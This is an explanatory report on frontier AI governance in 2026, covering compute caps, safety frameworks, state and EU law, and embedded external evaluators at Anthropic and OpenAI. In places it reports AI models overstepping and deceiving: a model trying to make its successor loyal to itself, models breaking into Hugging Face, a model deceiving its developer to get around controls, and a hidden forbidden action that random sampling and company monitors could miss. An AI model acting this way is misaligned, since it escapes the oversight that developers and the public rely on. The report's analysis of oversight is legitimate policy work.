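These estimates leave out the safety work that a company does in the time gained, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting a delay. That work can matter even if capabilities arrive no later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a lab that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research. The lab reaches new capabilities on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, depending on the assumed starting risk. Because the starting risk is an assumption, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, "two or three days" probably undervalues Anthropic's six weeks if the staff it moved to safety work make real progress.

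### Capability thresholds or caps on computing power

Lifland would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than adopt Amodei's rule of blocking models with inadequate safeguards. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend at most 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting this cap in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of runaway improvement, by a year. That is nearly three times the delay Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait, though the two estimates measure delays to different milestones.

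Under a cap, companies can still earn money from the rest of their chips. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

In its July proposals, the AI Futures Project itself made a strong argument for rules based on danger. It called a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, its best guess at the ideal system. A cap at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when fast progress is more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. A cap also gives a company no particular reason to choose a safer design. For example, if staff catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the company needs to stop using that model, and a limit on risk would reward it for doing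 so.

As an example of such a limit, the project suggested capping the risk that AI irreversibly takes over at roughly 1% per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of a takeover would be about 42%. The project acknowledged that this is enormously high. It proposed the cap because it assumed a 75% risk if development went at full speed, and thought the United States could lower that only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

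The strongest argument for a cap is that it doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a model is. That judgement proved hard for biological weapons in 2025. Deciding whether a company's monthly risk was 0.8% or 1.2% would be even harder, and the company would press for the lower figure. A government could also use such judgements to punish a company it disliked, as some observers suspected when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. A cap that sets the same percentage for everyone is harder to abuse in this way.

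But someone has to decide what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that many cases are borderline. In their supplements, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic accounting method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of total computing power, a company that reported using 15% on capability research could really be using about 21%.

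Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any waiting period or capability-based limit by using chips that nobody monitors. Even a ban on using a new model for research therefore requires a reliable account of what the company's chips are doing.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a company or country that pauses and restarts too early may gain no extra time in the critical period, and might even lose some. It favours caps that can change as evidence arrives. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that chips and unused methods pile up during a long international slowdown, so a project that secretly broke the rules could reach superintelligence within a week. A capability threshold would delay the slowdown until there was more evidence of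 danger and leave less time for this build-up, but only if testers promptly noticed that a model had crossed it.

The two approaches can also work together. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares caps with waiting periods and with "freezes", which bar a company from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research. A freeze is therefore a capability threshold for internal use. elifland and romeo judge caps to be about as good as the other two rules or slightly better, but would ideally combine a cap with one of them, because the cap slows research immediately and the other rule has more effect later. Starting with a cap seems best while the tests are still poor, because a cap can take effect before anyone has confirmed a dangerous capability. Governments can rely more on thresholds as assessors get better at measuring the risk.

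## Who checks that developers keep their frameworks

Thresholds, waiting periods and caps on computing power depend on someone noticing when a developer breaks them. At first, developers mostly checked their own compliance. California and the European Union have since given the frameworks some legal force. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, where they can see much more than before but seldom have the power to stop a developer.

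### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and Anthropic has had to brief the Trust regularly since April 2026, but the Trust can't stop a model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release that the risk thresholds would allow, so it can act before a model crosses one. It has this power under an agreement that OpenAI reached with Delaware's attorney general when the company restructured in October 2025.

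Under Google DeepMind's framework, the plan for responding to an early warning goes to company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for approval. The framework does not specify which of them makes the final decision.

A threshold decision can also go wrong without senior people hearing about it, so staff need a safe way to report a breach. Anthropic's policy on reporting noncompliance forbids retaliation. In February 2026, the company expanded its reporting channels and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help employees who have noticed something odd but don't want to accuse anyone. OpenAI's framework directs staff to the company's policy on raising concerns.

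California law adds some protection at all three companies. Large developers must give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and must not punish those who report them to the authorities. But the protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while doing other work may not qualify, and the law may not help Google DeepMind's many employees in London.

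NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the evaluators lost a contact who knew the systems, and other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

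### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

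| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that other industries already use. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

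Under the criteria, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't provide the safeguards a model requires. Most frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such decisions. It is also unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Several companies measure their risk against that of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without such a limit outsiders can't easily show that a company should have stopped sooner.

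These percentages measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly and behave carefully. The standard is also partly the team's own, since one member, Siméon Campos, led the earlier proposal on which the criteria are based. The study appeared two months before Anthropic, the highest scorer, withdrew its commitment to pause.

### Which developers promise to halt

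METR's comparison from the same month lists which policies include conditions for halting.

| What the policy includes | Developers |
|---|---|
| Conditions for halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

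Developers' commitments differ widely. Meta promises to stop development if it judges that a model has reached its critical threshold and it cannot reduce the risk. OpenAI has a similar rule for Critical models, while Google DeepMind treats a pause as only one option.

Amazon's safeguards apply when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. That wording would not have covered models such as Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, whose developers applied safeguards because they could not rule out that the models had crossed one.

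Halting conditions are also hard to apply when a policy lacks capability thresholds or commitments to thorough, regular testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds no capability thresholds in the policies of Naver and NVIDIA, which makes it difficult to predict when either company would halt. xAI's policy has thresholds, but METR did not find a commitment in it to bring out a model's full abilities in tests or to test at set times. A company that tests weakly or rarely may never learn that it should halt.

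### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, and companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice.

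| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Signatories submit it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
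| Duty to hold a model back | Only if the framework contains one | Only if the framework contains one | Signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |

California's $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major model. The European maximum for the same company would be $300 million. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026, and it can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

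The reporting rules have gaps too. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so it is debatable whether the law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

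### Whether a law can make a developer hold back

SB 53 lets California enforce a developer's promise to halt, but it doesn't require developers to make one. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Once Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause, California could no longer enforce that commitment.

The law therefore makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to stop training when a model passes 60 of 100 tests, but almost any response would satisfy a promise to consider appropriate measures. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, and the vague wording they found makes this harder to settle.

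The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their frameworks contained. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

The European Code goes furthest, because its test of acceptable risk covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it. Signatories must also act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, and if necessary they must withhold or recall the model. Neither American law requires developers to hold back because of a forecast.

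Each company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, which weakens this duty. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and a regulator can question a company's choice of tiers. But signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to it.

### Complaints so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the most direct accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the protections its framework required against misbehaviour by GPT-5.3-Codex itself. This was the first model to which OpenAI applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity.

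OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied, though it conceded that the requirement's wording was ambiguous. It interpreted the requirement as applying only to models that can also work on their own over long periods, an ability its tests had not found in GPT-5.3-Codex. The ambiguity may help OpenAI legally, but it doesn't excuse the framework, since OpenAI wrote it.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the voluntary Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. Anthropic was similarly accused of publishing its discussion of Mythos too late.

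As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have fined a developer for breaking its safety framework. This is not yet evidence that developers comply, because the laws are new and regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

After Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in his September essay, Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI.

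Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators need to work inside AI companies. External evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alert.

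Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to quite different arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What it sees | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team does | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether monitors would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
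| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, their written reasoning and past test records | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | One run in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

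Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. Six METR staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

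OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

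OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The rules on conversations also affect what the public learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the White House Accord but not Altman's promise, and he welcomes it anyway because OpenAI acted voluntarily.

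Apollo's narrow assignment is to test four specific claims, including one about whether training rewarded models for working against their developer, so readers will be able to judge whether it resolved them. METR's broader assignment at Anthropic gives it a better chance of finding problems that nobody thought to ask about, such as a crossed threshold that the company had overlooked.

### How independent the evaluators are

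*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, sets out conditions for credible evaluation. The signatories want evaluators to control what they write and to have no other significant business with the company. They also want companies to use several organisations and let them disagree in public.

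METR takes no payment from Anthropic and refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Accenture is a more doubtful choice because it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

Evaluators can have social ties to developers as well as financial ones. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The objection is serious, but few people have the skills to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them know one another.

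Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. No embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can stop a training run, a release or the internal use of a model.

The evaluators can publish their findings. METR did so on 5 November, when it questioned Anthropic's conclusion that its July models were below the AI research threshold. But the report appeared 16 weeks after the date it assessed, and the models had been in use in the meantime.

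Assessors may also have to wait for the company before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify when the finding is that a company has broken its own framework, because the public then learns of the breach only after the company has dealt with it.

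### Internal use, the hardest thing to check

A model's release date is public, and anyone can start testing the model then. But outsiders can't tell when a company's staff begin to use a model internally, which model it is, what work it does or whether someone has switched off its safeguards. The research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal model.

The laws do little to check how developers use models internally. California's SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use. The public does not see these summaries. The European rules apply to models that a company places on the market, so they may not cover a research model that never leaves an American company.

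For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. The developers took part voluntarily and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

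Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can't publish those results, but it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. If Transluce found such a model dangerous, the committee could act, but outsiders might not learn of the danger.

Even evaluators with full access have more material than they can read. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks in a month and a model hides a forbidden action in 20 of them. Evaluators who read the records of 1,000 tasks chosen at random have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the 20. To raise the chance to 88%, they would have to read the records of 100,000 tasks.

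In practice, evaluators would use the company's monitors to pick out suspicious records, so they would probably miss whatever the monitors miss. OpenAI had not applied its monitors to the tests that led to the July break-in, so evaluators who looked only at flagged records would have found nothing wrong. To catch a failure like that, evaluators need a complete list of the places where a company runs its models, which only the company can supply.
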